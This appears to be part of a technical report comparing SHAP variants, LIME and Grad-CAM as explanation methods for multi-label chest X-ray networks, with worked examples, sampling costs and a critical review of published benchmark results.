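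$$\pi(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

For an image with four regions, the two methods weight a copy as follows:

| Regions visible | LIME's default weight | KernelSHAP's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |

LIME's weights fall steadily as more of the image is hidden, whereas KernelSHAP's are symmetric. KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the full image and the fully hidden one, so the linear model must match the CNN's output on both exactly. In the two-region example, this fixes the constant at −2 and the sum of the coefficients at 4. The other two copies alone would give coefficients of 2 for the fluid and 1 for the catheter, which add up to only 3. Both copies have the same weight, so the fit splits the missing 1 equally, giving 2.5 and 1.5.

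*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes the estimate as drawing copies with probability proportional to this weight and then giving each one equal weight in the fit. With 50 superpixels, a little over half of the copies drawn this way have at most five superpixels visible or at most five hidden, whereas LIME almost never draws such copies.

Alam and colleagues used KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples for their chest X-ray maps. With 50 superpixels, 1,000 samples cover less than a trillionth of the possible subsets. Treating each pixel as a region would be even harder. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to do this for a handwritten digit, and a 224 by 224 X-ray has 64 times as many pixels as the digit image.

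KernelSHAP can take an hour or more to explain a network's output on a 3D scan. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) used it on eight test scans to explain a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen on whole-body CT. They reused earlier results for any part of a scan that a copy left unchanged. An explanation based on whole organs used 1,000 copies and took about an hour, while one based on several hundred small blocks used 2,000 copies and took two to two and a half hours.

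Each explanation covered only about nine organs, and nine organs have just 512 subsets. Running all 512 would have taken about half as long as sampling and left no sampling error. The subsets are worth counting before choosing a sample size, especially when the regions are anatomical structures rather than superpixels.

### GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP: values for single pixels

GradientSHAP gives every pixel a value by averaging gradients. It picks a random baseline image $r$ from a background set, picks a random point on the straight path from that baseline to the X-ray $x$, and computes the gradient there. In the notation of the report's other formulas, pixel $u$ gets

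$$\phi_u=\mathbb{E}_{r,t}\left[(x_u-r_u)\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_u}\Big|_{\,r+t(x-r)}\right]$$

with $t$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. This is integrated gradients averaged over many baselines. innsight's *Expected Gradients*, the documentation of an R package, gives the same formula and treats "expected gradients" and "GradSHAP" as two names for one method. According to Captum's *GradientShap*, the documentation of a PyTorch library, the method assumes that the input features are independent and that a linear model can explain the output.

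SHAP's GradientExplainer uses 200 samples by default. Each label needs its own gradients, so 14 labels take 2,800 gradient computations. Explaining only the highest-scoring labels has the same drawback as in the LIME package.

DeepSHAP builds on the earlier method DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation on the X-ray with its activation on a baseline and passes the differences back through the network. At a ReLU, it replaces the bent function with a straight line between the two activations. Lundberg and Lee describe the result as an approximation that assumes the inputs are independent and the network is linear. The computation DeepSHAP needs grows in proportion to the number of background images. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 images for a good estimate of the average score and 1,000 for a very good one.

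A single ReLU shows how both shortcuts go wrong. Suppose a unit outputs ReLU(2a + b − 1), where a is 1 if the fluid is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and b is the same for the catheter. The output is 0 with both hidden, 1 with only the fluid visible, 0 with only the catheter visible, and 2 with both visible. The Shapley values are therefore 1.5 for the fluid and 0.5 for the catheter.

GradientSHAP with a fully hidden baseline fades both regions in together. The unit stays at zero for the first third of the path, and after that the gradients are 2 and 1, so the averages over the whole path are 1.33 and 0.67. With DeepSHAP, the unit's input rises by 3 and its output by 2, so the method uses a line with a slope of 2/3 and gets the same values. Both pairs add up to 2, like the true values, but the catheter's value is a third too high. By default, the SHAP package checks whether DeepSHAP's values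 add up to the change in score. This can detect a layer the software doesn't handle properly, but not a wrong split with the correct total.

Maps of single pixels are also hard to read. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, warns that SHAP values for raw pixels can look noisy or biologically implausible, and calls the use of SHAP on whole image networks experimental. Both gradient-based explainers in the SHAP package can instead compute SHAP values for the input of a chosen layer. Summing these values over channels gives a coarse grid like Grad-CAM's, which is probably easier to interpret than 50,176 pixels.

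### PartitionSHAP: rectangles that get smaller

PartitionSHAP doesn't need superpixels or gradients. It cuts the image in half along its longer side, divides the change in score between the halves, and then cuts the more important pieces again. While it divides one half, it keeps the other either fully visible or fully hidden, which avoids most subsets. According to the SHAP documentation, if the cuts are balanced, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of final pieces, so 50 pieces need on the order of 2,500 runs instead of 10¹⁵.

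The square of 50,176 pixels is still 2.5 billion, so the user sets a budget of network runs. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues explain in *ShapBPT* (2026) that each cut takes two runs and that the algorithm always cuts the piece with the largest total value. When the budget runs out, the algorithm spreads each piece's value evenly over its pixels, which is why these maps look like a patchwork of rectangles. A piece that contains strong evidence for a label and equally strong evidence against it has a total near zero, so the algorithm may never cut it.

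The results are Owen values, which can differ from Shapley values even with unlimited model evaluations. Suppose there is one patch of fluid on the left side of the image and two on the right, and the network gives a high score if any of them is visible. The three patches are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. PartitionSHAP first gives each half of the image 1/2 and then splits the right half's share, so the left patch gets 1/2 and each right patch gets 1/4. Moving the first cut would change the map, even for the same network and X-ray.

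Rashid and colleagues replace the rectangles with pieces that follow colour and shape. On everyday photographs, their maps matched objects better than PartitionSHAP's did with the same number of runs. They also asked 20 people to rank four kinds of map. Their own method came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and PartitionSHAP in 6%. People may prefer maps that follow an object's outline, whether or not the network used it. The advantage could well be smaller on X-rays, for the same reasons that superpixels fit them poorly.

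### Which SHAP a paper used

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, count 24 algorithms for estimating Shapley values. The four that a reader is most likely to meet in work on images differ in nearly everything except the name:

| Variant | What it assumes | Typical cost | Map made of |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Regions can be hidden independently | 1,000 runs or more, shared by all labels | Superpixels |
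| GradientSHAP | Fading the image in gradually is a good stand-in for hiding parts of it | 200 gradients per label | Pixels |
| DeepSHAP | Straight lines can replace the ReLUs | 100 to 1,000 backward passes per label | Pixels |
| PartitionSHAP | A fixed series of cuts groups the image sensibly | Two runs per cut, often 100 to 1,000 in all | Rectangles |

SHAP variants in the same study can also use different baselines. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which compares explanation methods for very large images, used a blurred baseline for PartitionSHAP and an average image for h-Shap, another hierarchical variant. If the two maps differ, the algorithm or the baseline could be the cause.

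Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how features were removed, which baselines and estimation algorithm were used, and whether the estimates had converged. For images, papers should also report the size and shape of the regions. If a paper says only "we used SHAP", readers can't reproduce its result or infer much from it about the other variants.

### Copies that look like no real X-ray

KernelSHAP relies heavily on images that no scanner would produce. With 50 superpixels, about one sampled copy in nine shows only one region. The network was never trained on such images, so its logit for them may be nearly arbitrary. The fully hidden image matters even more, because its logit sets the total that the SHAP values must add up to. If the network gave a black image an effusion logit of 1 instead of −2, the SHAP values in the example would add up to 1 instead of 4.

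One response is to make the copies more realistic. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) examines a model that predicts lung cancer risk from CT scans. It treats each nodule as a region and removes it by inpainting, which fills the gap with generated tissue. Simpler ways of removing nodules often gave unrealistic images and inconsistent explanations. The resulting values from inpainting varied little between repeated estimates. Using whole nodules also keeps the number of subsets small, at 32 for a scan with five nodules.

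Realistic filling doesn't always give a better map, though. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) compares blacking out regions with filling them with healthy tissue, using models that answer questions about X-rays. Its method, which isn't based on Shapley values, reached an IoU of 45.6% with blacking out and 41.1% with filling. To check whether the blacking out was itself disturbing the models, the study also blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere in the image. This lowered the probability of the original answer much less than hiding the selected region did.

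That control takes little work and is just as effective for a CNN, provided the second box covers comparable anatomy. It is weaker to test a map by removing the top-ranked regions with the same fill used to make it. Brioso and colleagues replaced regions with air both to make their maps and to test them, so any unusual response by the network to patches of air would have helped the maps pass.

### Regions that depend on one another

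The pixels of an effusion are strongly related to their neighbours, and findings are related too, since many patients with an effusion also have a catheter. KernelSHAP doesn't account for these relationships when it hides one region and leaves a related one visible. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP so that a hidden region takes the values it would plausibly have, given what is still visible. They then assumed independence to make the calculation practical. Chen and colleagues call the original version conditional Shapley values and the simplified one marginal Shapley values.

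The conditional version can give credit to features the network ignores. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a catheter is visible and 0 if not, regardless of fluid, and that 20% of all patients have a catheter, compared with 60% of patients with an effusion. A generative model that fills hidden regions realistically will draw catheters at those rates, so the average output is 0.2 with both regions hidden, 0.6 with only the fluid visible, and 1 whenever the real catheter is visible. The Shapley values are then 0.2 for the fluid and 0.6 for the catheter. Plain black patches would give 0 and 1, provided the network still outputs 1 when the catheter is visible and 0 when it is hidden.

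For someone looking for shortcuts in a model, 0 and 1 is the right answer, and the realistic version hides part of the problem. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about tabular data, where the marginal version is better for finding out what a model uses and the conditional version is better for finding out which information its predictions carry. The unrealistic copies are therefore partly justified.

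Another solution is to group related regions. PartitionSHAP gives each group the credit it would get as one unit, so the group's total doesn't depend on how the network's output changes when the group is broken up. This helps only if the cuts keep related regions together, which a rectangular cut through the middle of an effusion doesn't do. Brioso and colleagues used organ outlines to keep them together. Regular blocks scored higher than whole organs on most of their removal tests, partly because some blocks contained the structure the network was supposed to outline. Once the scores were put on a common scale, blocks cut along organ boundaries did best at explaining false positives.

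### The baseline sets the question

SHAP baselines, like LIME's, can resemble real medical features. SHAP users can also average over a background set of real X-rays. Chen and colleagues prefer this to using a single baseline, because no one image can represent "no information" and a region that matches the baseline gets no credit.

SHAP values depend on the choice of background set. For a network that just adds up weighted pixels, a pixel's value is its weight times its difference from the background average. For example, a pixel in an effusion with a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of 1 gets 0.9 against a black background and 0.4 against a mixed set of patients with an average of 0.5. Against other patients with effusions in the same place, whose average is also 0.9, it gets 0. Each value is correct for its background set, but the last one explains why this patient scores differently from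 other patients with effusions, which is rarely what a radiologist wants to know.

Averaging over backgrounds takes a lot of computation with KernelSHAP, since 1,000 copies with 100 backgrounds each require 100,000 network runs. Averaging also pastes pieces of one patient's X-ray into another's, which creates another kind of unrealistic image. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP already use background sets, so averaging adds little computation to them.

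### Too few samples

Covert and Lee found that KernelSHAP's error comes almost entirely from random sampling rather than bias. As with LIME, halving the error takes about four times as many copies. A correct sum doesn't show that there are enough copies, because KernelSHAP forces the values to add up correctly however few it uses.

In the two-region example, suppose the sample contains only the copy with the fluid visible. The fit then assigns 2 to the fluid and the remaining 2 to the catheter. If the sample contains only the copy with the catheter visible, the fit assigns 3 to the fluid and 1 to the catheter. Both pairs of values are wrong, even though each adds up to 4.

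Sampling each copy together with its opposite, in which the visible and hidden regions are swapped, solves this example exactly. Covert and Lee found that such pairs speed up the estimates in general, and *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, paired KernelSHAP converged fastest on data with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that take more samples for the features whose effects vary most did better. The benchmark used tabular data, not images, but an X-ray cut into 280 superpixels, most of them irrelevant to the label, probably resembles the 280-feature case.

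Covert and Lee also show how to estimate the uncertainty of each value and stop sampling once it is small enough. Chen and colleagues caution that the order of the features can still change after that point. People often look at the order of regions in a heat map, so two regions whose values differ by less than their uncertainty shouldn't get visibly different colours.

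## How the methods compare on medical images

*PulmoSight-XAI* applied all four methods and three others to a network with 14 chest X-ray labels, but compared the maps by eye. On X-rays known to be positive, the gradient-based maps followed the outline of the heart for cardiomegaly, the edge of the lung for pneumothorax and the hardware for support devices. For atelectasis, they covered a wider area than LIME's maps.

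Each of the quantitative studies left out at least one of the four methods, and most used single-label networks. Any ranking of all four therefore has to combine results from different networks, images and measures.

### Grad-CAM against radiologists

Saporta and colleagues made the most thorough measurements on a multi-label network, testing seven methods on the ten CheXlocalize findings. The methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion (covering one square of the image at a time) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the score back through the layers to the pixels. They did not test LIME, SHAP or Guided Backpropagation. The closest methods to SHAP that they tested were integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP build on.

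The team trained DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4 on CheXpert images of 320 by 320 pixels, and averaged the maps from several saved copies of each network. To turn a map into a region for the IoU, they used Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. They first blurred the speckled maps from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP with filters 50 to 100 pixels wide, which removes the fine detail that is the main reason for making a pixel-level map.

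Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference outlines serves as the human benchmark. The radiologists knew which findings were present but the network had to detect them, so the main comparison covers only the findings it detected.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 was generally the most accurate combination. Its IoU was on average 26.6% below the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% below theirs (15.0% to 43.2%). These differences are relative, so if the radiologists' IoU were 0.50, Grad-CAM's would be about 0.37. Saporta and colleagues appear to have picked this combination by its results on the same test X-rays, which would make it look slightly more accurate than it is. Averaging over copies of the network also helped. The best single copy had a lower IoU on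 all ten findings and a lower hit rate on six, so Grad-CAM on one ordinary network would probably produce somewhat worse maps.

Results varied a lot between findings. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM scored 76.2% below the radiologists on IoU and 65.9% below them on hit rate. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for atelectasis and consolidation, by 56.1% for consolidation. This is probably because consolidation has vague borders, so two radiologists can outline the same patch quite differently. On hit rate, Grad-CAM was significantly worse for seven findings and significantly better for none. If the 26.6% is a plain average of the ten percentages, leaving out consolidation would raise it to about 36%.

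The network detected support devices very well, but Grad-CAM located them poorly. The network's AUROC (the same measure as AUC) was 0.969, one of the highest of the ten, while Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357. The radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9. Tubes and wires are much thinner than a grid cell, so a Grad-CAM map can be centred near a catheter and still miss it. The outlining instructions may also have lowered Grad-CAM's hit rate. Radiologists outlined pacemakers, tubes, central lines and stents, but ignored ECG wires and external stickers. If the network used ECG wires to score the label, a map that correctly highlighted them would count as a miss.

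*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports a similar gap for a DenseNet-121 trained on images from a different hospital, the NIH. The CheXpert images, which come from Stanford, were new to this network. On 520 CheXpert findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 and the radiologists' was 0.888, a relative shortfall of 35%. Over all annotated findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.541 on CheXpert, 0.487 on NIH images and 0.327 on VinDr-CXR, which comes from two hospitals in Vietnam. The maps were no worse on CheXpert than on NIH images, and the differences may come largely from which findings each collection contains. For example, the hit rate for cardiomegaly alone was 0.964 on NIH images.

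### Size, shape and number

Saporta and colleagues also measured how a finding's geometry affects the maps. For each detected finding, they recorded its share of the image, its elongation (the length divided by the width of the tightest rectangle around it), how poorly it fills that rectangle, and the number of separate instances. They fitted a separate straight line for each feature.

Larger findings had better maps. The regression coefficient for IoU was 0.566 for size, −0.425 for elongation and −0.256 for failing to fill the rectangle. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how it scaled the features, either by standard deviation or from 0 for the smallest value to 1 for the largest. It must have used the second, because a coefficient per standard deviation can't exceed about 0.5 when the outcome runs from 0 to 1. On that reading, the fitted IoU rises by 0.566 from the smallest finding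 to the largest. Because each regression uses only one feature, the results can't separate the effect of being small from that of being thin.

The number of instances had no clear effect on Grad-CAM's hit rate, but Grad-CAM fell further behind the radiologists as the number increased. The radiologists must therefore have done better when there were several instances, perhaps because they could mark the most obvious one. Grad-CAM often merged the instances into one large highlight, whose highest point can lie on normal tissue between them.

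Maps also overlapped better with the outlines when the network was more confident. The rank correlation was 0.285 over all findings and 0.690 for pleural effusion. Some of this correlation may come from how Saporta and colleagues analysed the full test set. They blanked any map whose label scored below a cut-off, so a missed finding got both a low confidence and an IoU of 0. They suggest that maps may be safer to use with confident positive predictions, but a network that confidently relies on a shortcut would be an exception.

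### Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the same network

Alam and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, LIME, KernelSHAP and LRP on one DenseNet-121 with CheXpert's 14 labels. They used the 234 validation X-rays, the CheXlocalize outlines and Otsu's method, a design similar to that of Saporta and colleagues. Their DenseNet-121 was much weaker than Saporta's network, with a weighted average AUROC of 0.76. It performed barely better than chance for atelectasis, consolidation and lung lesion, so the maps for those labels explain predictions that are close to guesses.

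Grad-CAM had the most even IoU across the findings, and its highest average was 0.234, for cardiomegaly. LIME's highest was 0.225, for edema. KernelSHAP had the highest average of the three, 0.301 for pneumothorax, but only eight X-rays in the test set showed a pneumothorax, and KernelSHAP produced nothing useful for consolidation, enlarged cardiomediastinum or lung lesion. Alam and colleagues ran the methods with standard settings. For LIME, that normally means Quickshift superpixels, which did worst in Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar's chest X-ray tests, so other settings might have improved LIME's results.

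The hit rates give a different order:

| Finding | Network's AUROC | Positive X-rays | LIME | KernelSHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.91 | 67 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| Support devices | 0.89 | 107 | 0.271 | 0.094 | 0.037 |
| Lung opacity | 0.87 | 126 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.024 |
| Edema | 0.87 | 45 | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.155 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.80 | 68 | 0.311 | 0.193 | 0.176 |
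| Pneumothorax | 0.68 | 8 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.60 | 109 | 0.092 | 0 | 0.164 |
| Atelectasis | 0.53 | 80 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.063 |
| Lung lesion | 0.53 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consolidation | 0.51 | 33 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.061 |

LIME had a higher hit rate than Grad-CAM on six of the ten findings, although the difference for edema was only 0.001. Grad-CAM did better on three, two of which the network could barely detect. LIME was ahead on the findings that the network detected well.

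I would not put much weight on these numbers, however, and neither should anyone choosing a method.

The Grad-CAM hit rates are implausibly low. The rate for cardiomegaly was 0.176, which a random point would match if the heart filled between a fifth and a sixth of the image. For effusion it was zero, although the network's AUROC was 0.91. The other DenseNet-121 reached an overall hit rate of 0.541 on CheXpert images. LRP had the highest hit rate on five of the ten findings, with 0.706 for cardiomegaly, which Alam and colleagues attribute to maps that cover most of the image. Covering more of the image wouldn't raise the hit rate if only the map's highest point counted, so it is unclear what their hit rate measured.

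### One X-ray with two labels

Alam and colleagues also examined individual X-rays, including one with both lung opacity and support devices. They chose this X-ray because it had the highest predicted probability among those with several labels. The network gave the two labels probabilities of 0.58 and 0.92.

LIME's opacity map partly covered two of the three outlined areas but also marked the left shoulder and an artefact on top of it. Its devices map covered much of the left side of the body and again included an artefact. KernelSHAP's opacity map overlapped two of the three areas and also marked the shoulder, arm and neck, while its devices map covered everything except the middle of the image. Grad-CAM's opacity map marked nothing as relevant, and its devices map highlighted a broad area in the middle and upper right.

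The LRP maps provide a useful yardstick, because they covered practically the whole image. A map that highlights everything has an IoU equal to the share of the image inside the outline. The IoUs for this X-ray and for the two with the highest probability for each label were:

| X-ray and label | LIME | KernelSHAP | Grad-CAM | LRP (nearly the whole image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels: lung opacity | 0.31 | 0.17 | none | 0.12 |
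| Two labels: support devices | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Highest opacity probability | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Highest devices probability | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

LIME scored 0.31 for opacity, well above the 0.12 for highlighting everything. For the devices on the same X-ray, LIME and Grad-CAM scored only slightly higher than highlighting everything would, and KernelSHAP scored lower. On the X-ray with the highest opacity probability, no method did better than highlighting everything.

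Grad-CAM's missing opacity map is odd because the predicted probability of 0.58 corresponds to a positive logit, about 0.32. In a standard DenseNet-121, an entirely blank map at the pooled layer would mean that no location raised the score and that the bias term supplied all of it. That is possible, but an extra layer in the head or a map taken from the wrong layer could also explain it. One X-ray isn't enough to determine which method handles two labels better, and no radiologist assessed these maps.

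### Single-label studies of the lung and brain

Other comparisons of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM used networks that assign each image to exactly one class. These comparisons can't test whether a map changes correctly from one label to another on the same image, but they show how often the methods agree.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, trained an Inception v3 network on 80% of 35,893 chest X-rays to identify six classes: healthy, lung cancer, pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.74. For each test X-ray, they compared the pixels that each method ranked highest and found consistently low overlap between all pairs of methods.

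Two methods can highlight the same mass and still have low overlap. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, whereas a Grad-CAM highlight is brightest in the middle, so their top 5% of pixels can differ. But the maps also matched radiologists' boxes poorly on 921 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, where all three methods often missed the finding.

A radiologist with more than ten years' experience then scored the maps for 40 X-rays with cancer and 20 healthy ones, from 0 for clinically irrelevant to 3 for fully relevant. Most maps from all three methods scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. For one obvious mass near the root of the lung, LIME and Grad-CAM scored 0 and SHAP scored 1. The scores for healthy X-rays are hard to interpret because there is no disease to locate. Only one radiologist scored the maps, and Rafferty and colleagues were introducing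 a competing method that explains predictions through clinical concepts.

LIME and SHAP can agree with each other more than with Grad-CAM. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* compared scores from the three methods' maps on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The rank correlation between LIME and SHAP was 0.508 to 0.615, while Grad-CAM's correlation with either was 0.079 to 0.222. LIME and SHAP both hide parts of the image, which fits this result, but the transformer may also have contributed, because Grad-CAM's design suits CNNs better. Grad-CAM's hit rate on the 520 CheXpert findings was 0.381 with the transformer and 0.575 with the DenseNet, which is a CNN.

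On brain MRI, the order depended on the measure. Alelyani, Alamri and colleagues (2026), in *A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of tumour from scans without one. It was right on 98.93% of 1,311 test images, so a weak network is not the problem here. They compared the methods on 24 images:

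| Method | Focus ratio | Drop in score after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.678 | 0.550 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.581 |
| SHAP | 0.526 | 0.554 |

Alelyani and colleagues interpret the focus ratio as the concentration of the map within tumour regions, and Grad-CAM clearly led on that measure. However, the paper doesn't define the ratio or describe any tumour outlines, so it is uncertain how well the ratio measures location. In the deletion test, removing the areas that LIME ranked highest lowered the score most. This is weak evidence for LIME, because the gap of 0.031 comes from 24 images and the paper gives no margin of error. LIME may also have had an advantage because it builds its maps by hiding regions, which is close to what the deletion test does.

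### Running times and repeatability

Balve and Hendrix (2024), in *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images*, timed three of the methods on another single-label network. It sorted cropped mammograms into normal, benign and malignant. The average times per image were:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.48 |
| LIME | 50.5 |

Grad-CAM was about 15 times as fast as KernelSHAP and 174 times as fast as LIME. LIME took about 11 times as long as KernelSHAP, probably because of settings or software, since both methods spend most of their time running the network on altered copies of the image. That ratio may differ in other setups.

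With several labels, Grad-CAM's speed advantage shrinks, because KernelSHAP and LIME can reuse one batch of perturbed copies of the image for all of them. Fourteen Grad-CAM maps would take up to 14 × 0.29 = 4.1 seconds, nearly as long as one run of KernelSHAP. However, this network had only three convolutional layers, and a larger one would take longer to process each copy.

Grad-CAM gives the same map each time for the same network and image, but LIME and KernelSHAP maps can vary between runs because both methods use randomly altered copies of the image. When Balve and Hendrix ran each method five times on one mammogram, LIME's maps differed substantially and KernelSHAP's differed less. They don't report a numerical measure of the variation.

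They also judged Grad-CAM's maps the most convincing, with rounded highlights for benign lumps and irregular ones for malignant lumps. This result is unlikely to hold for whole X-rays, because the team had cropped each abnormal image around the lump, which makes it hard for a map to miss. The last convolutional layer also had a 53 by 53 grid, which can show shapes that a 7 by 7 grid couldn't. The network was weak, with an accuracy of 0.77 on 48 test images, compared with 0.65 for always answering "normal", and it recognised only 48% of malignant cases.

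### Rankings change with the network and the measure

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues) tested 11 methods, including Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation but not LIME or SHAP. It used a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-Base and CLIP, on ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection. It left out ChestMNIST, the collection's multi-label chest X-ray set, because class imbalance led to degenerate predictions. The results therefore cover only single-label tasks. They are also limited to images that the network classified correctly.

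Two of their measures show how much the choice of test matters. Insertion reveals pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the network's confidence recovers, so higher is better. Deletion removes them in the same order and records how much confidence remains, so lower is better. For the ResNet-50 on photographs, the results were:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 |
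| Guided Backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 |
| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 |

Grad-CAM was the best of the 11 methods on insertion and the worst on deletion. With its broad highlights, insertion reveals a whole object early, which helps the network recognise it. With pixel-level maps, deletion removes scattered points first, and the resulting speckled image may disrupt the network's prediction whether or not those points mattered most.

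The rankings also depend on the type of image. On OrganAMNIST, a set of CT images, Grad-CAM's insertion score with a ResNet-50 was 0.316, the lowest of the 11 methods. Its average rank over all six measures, where 1 is best, worsened from 2.67 on photographs to 7.78 on CT. Guided Backpropagation led on skin images, with an average rank of 4.17. Over all image types, Grad-CAM ranked first on ViT-Base, second on CLIP and fourth on ResNet-50, while Guided Backpropagation ranked fourth, eighth and sixth on the same models.

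The average ranks are less reliable than the individual scores. Two of the six measures have identical values throughout the ResNet-50 results, so averaging their ranks counts the same result twice. The supplement also gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 4.50 on photographs, not 2.67. On two of the medical datasets, the ResNet-50 put nearly every image in one class, which leaves little for a map to explain. None of the six measures uses a radiologist's outline. The reversal between insertion and deletion doesn't depend on the ranks, though, and is enough to show that the best method depends on the test.

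### Where Grad-CAM's advantage holds

Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all explain each label's own score, which gives them an advantage over Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely depend on the label. Grad-CAM is faster and more repeatable than LIME and SHAP, which is especially useful when a reader needs one or two maps straight away.

However, repeatability doesn't guarantee stability. Kowsar and colleagues added slight noise to photographs and measured how much each method's map changed. With the ResNet-50, the change was 0.575 for Grad-CAM and 0.223 for Guided Backpropagation, and only one of the 11 methods produced maps that changed more than Grad-CAM's. The smaller change for Guided Backpropagation is weak evidence in its favor, because a map that largely redraws the image will change little when the image changes little.

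Grad-CAM's coarse grid is usually sufficient for large findings, as the hit rate of 0.964 for cardiomegaly suggests. But the heart is in nearly the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a map that always highlighted that area would also score well. A high hit rate is therefore weaker evidence of a good map for cardiomegaly than for a finding that can appear anywhere in the lungs.

Grad-CAM has no such advantage for lung lesions, catheters or findings in several places. Hiding regions may work better for some of them, since LIME had a higher hit rate for support devices (0.271 against 0.037), but those figures come from the comparison whose hit rates are doubtful. HiResCAM wouldn't help on a standard DenseNet-121 because its last-layer map is the same as Grad-CAM's. For a small nodule or a thin tube, a finer layer or smaller superpixels are more promising, as long as someone checks that hiding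 the highlighted area lowers the label's score.

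## What goes wrong when an image has several labels

Based on the counts in *PulmoSight-XAI*, frontal training images with more than one label have about six on average. With one map per label, six maps of the same chest will overlap, and some will look alike. This may come from the patient, the network, the mapping method or just the way the software colours the result, and each cause calls for a different response.

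### Findings that occur together

Patients with a large effusion often have a chest drain, so a network can learn to use the drain as evidence of effusion. Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP may then all mark the drain on the effusion map, which is correct because the network used it. This is why the catheter appeared on the effusion map in the 2 by 2 Grad-CAM example.

This does harm when only one of the two findings is present. In the LIME example, the effusion logit was −2 with neither fluid nor catheter visible and −1 with only the catheter. If a patient's fluid has drained but the catheter is still in place, the network gives an effusion probability of 0.27 instead of 0.12. The network would therefore tend to raise false alarms in patients who have already been treated.

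A map of one X-ray can raise this suspicion but not confirm it. Researchers can test it by comparing the network's effusion scores for patients who have a drain but no fluid with its scores for patients who have neither, or by hiding the drain in the image and running the network again.

Finer labels may help. Draelos and Carin split their CT network's labels by location, which turned 80 labels into 131. They did this partly because a catheter in the lung is often a small drain for a pneumothorax, while one in the superior vena cava (the large vein above the heart) is a central line. The network then has to learn to tell the two apart, but it can still use either as evidence for something else. Their mask loss doesn't prevent this, because the allowed region for a left-sided effusion is the left lung, and the tube that drains the effusion is mostly there too.

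In an ensemble, one label can also affect another after the networks have processed the image. *PulmoSight-XAI* uses five networks for each view, and the programs that combine their scores also receive summary figures, such as how many labels scored above 0.5 and how the labels rank. A high edema score could therefore raise the final pneumonia score, and a heat map of any single network would not show this effect.

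### Labels that share feature maps or overlap

In a network with a pooled head, all labels use the same feature maps, and only the final weights differ. Before the ReLU, the difference between the Grad-CAM maps for labels $a$ and $b$ is

$$L^a_{ij}-L^b_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k (w^k_a-w^k_b)\,A^k_{ij}$$

Two labels with similar weights will therefore get similar maps on every image. Take effusion and atelectasis, which can both look like a white area at the base of the lung. Suppose one feature map responds to the white area with a 4 in the bottom left cell of a 2 by 2 grid, and another responds to the curved upper edge of the fluid with a 1 in the top left cell. The weights are (3, 2) for effusion and (3, 0) for atelectasis:

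| | Bottom left | Top left |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 3 | 0.5 |
| Atelectasis | 3 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.5 |

After normalisation, the two maps differ only by a faint patch of 0.17 in the top left, which is easy to miss in colour. Subtracting one raw map from the other cancels the white area and leaves 0.5 at the edge of the fluid. With no constant terms in the logits, this is also the difference between them, 3.5 and 3.

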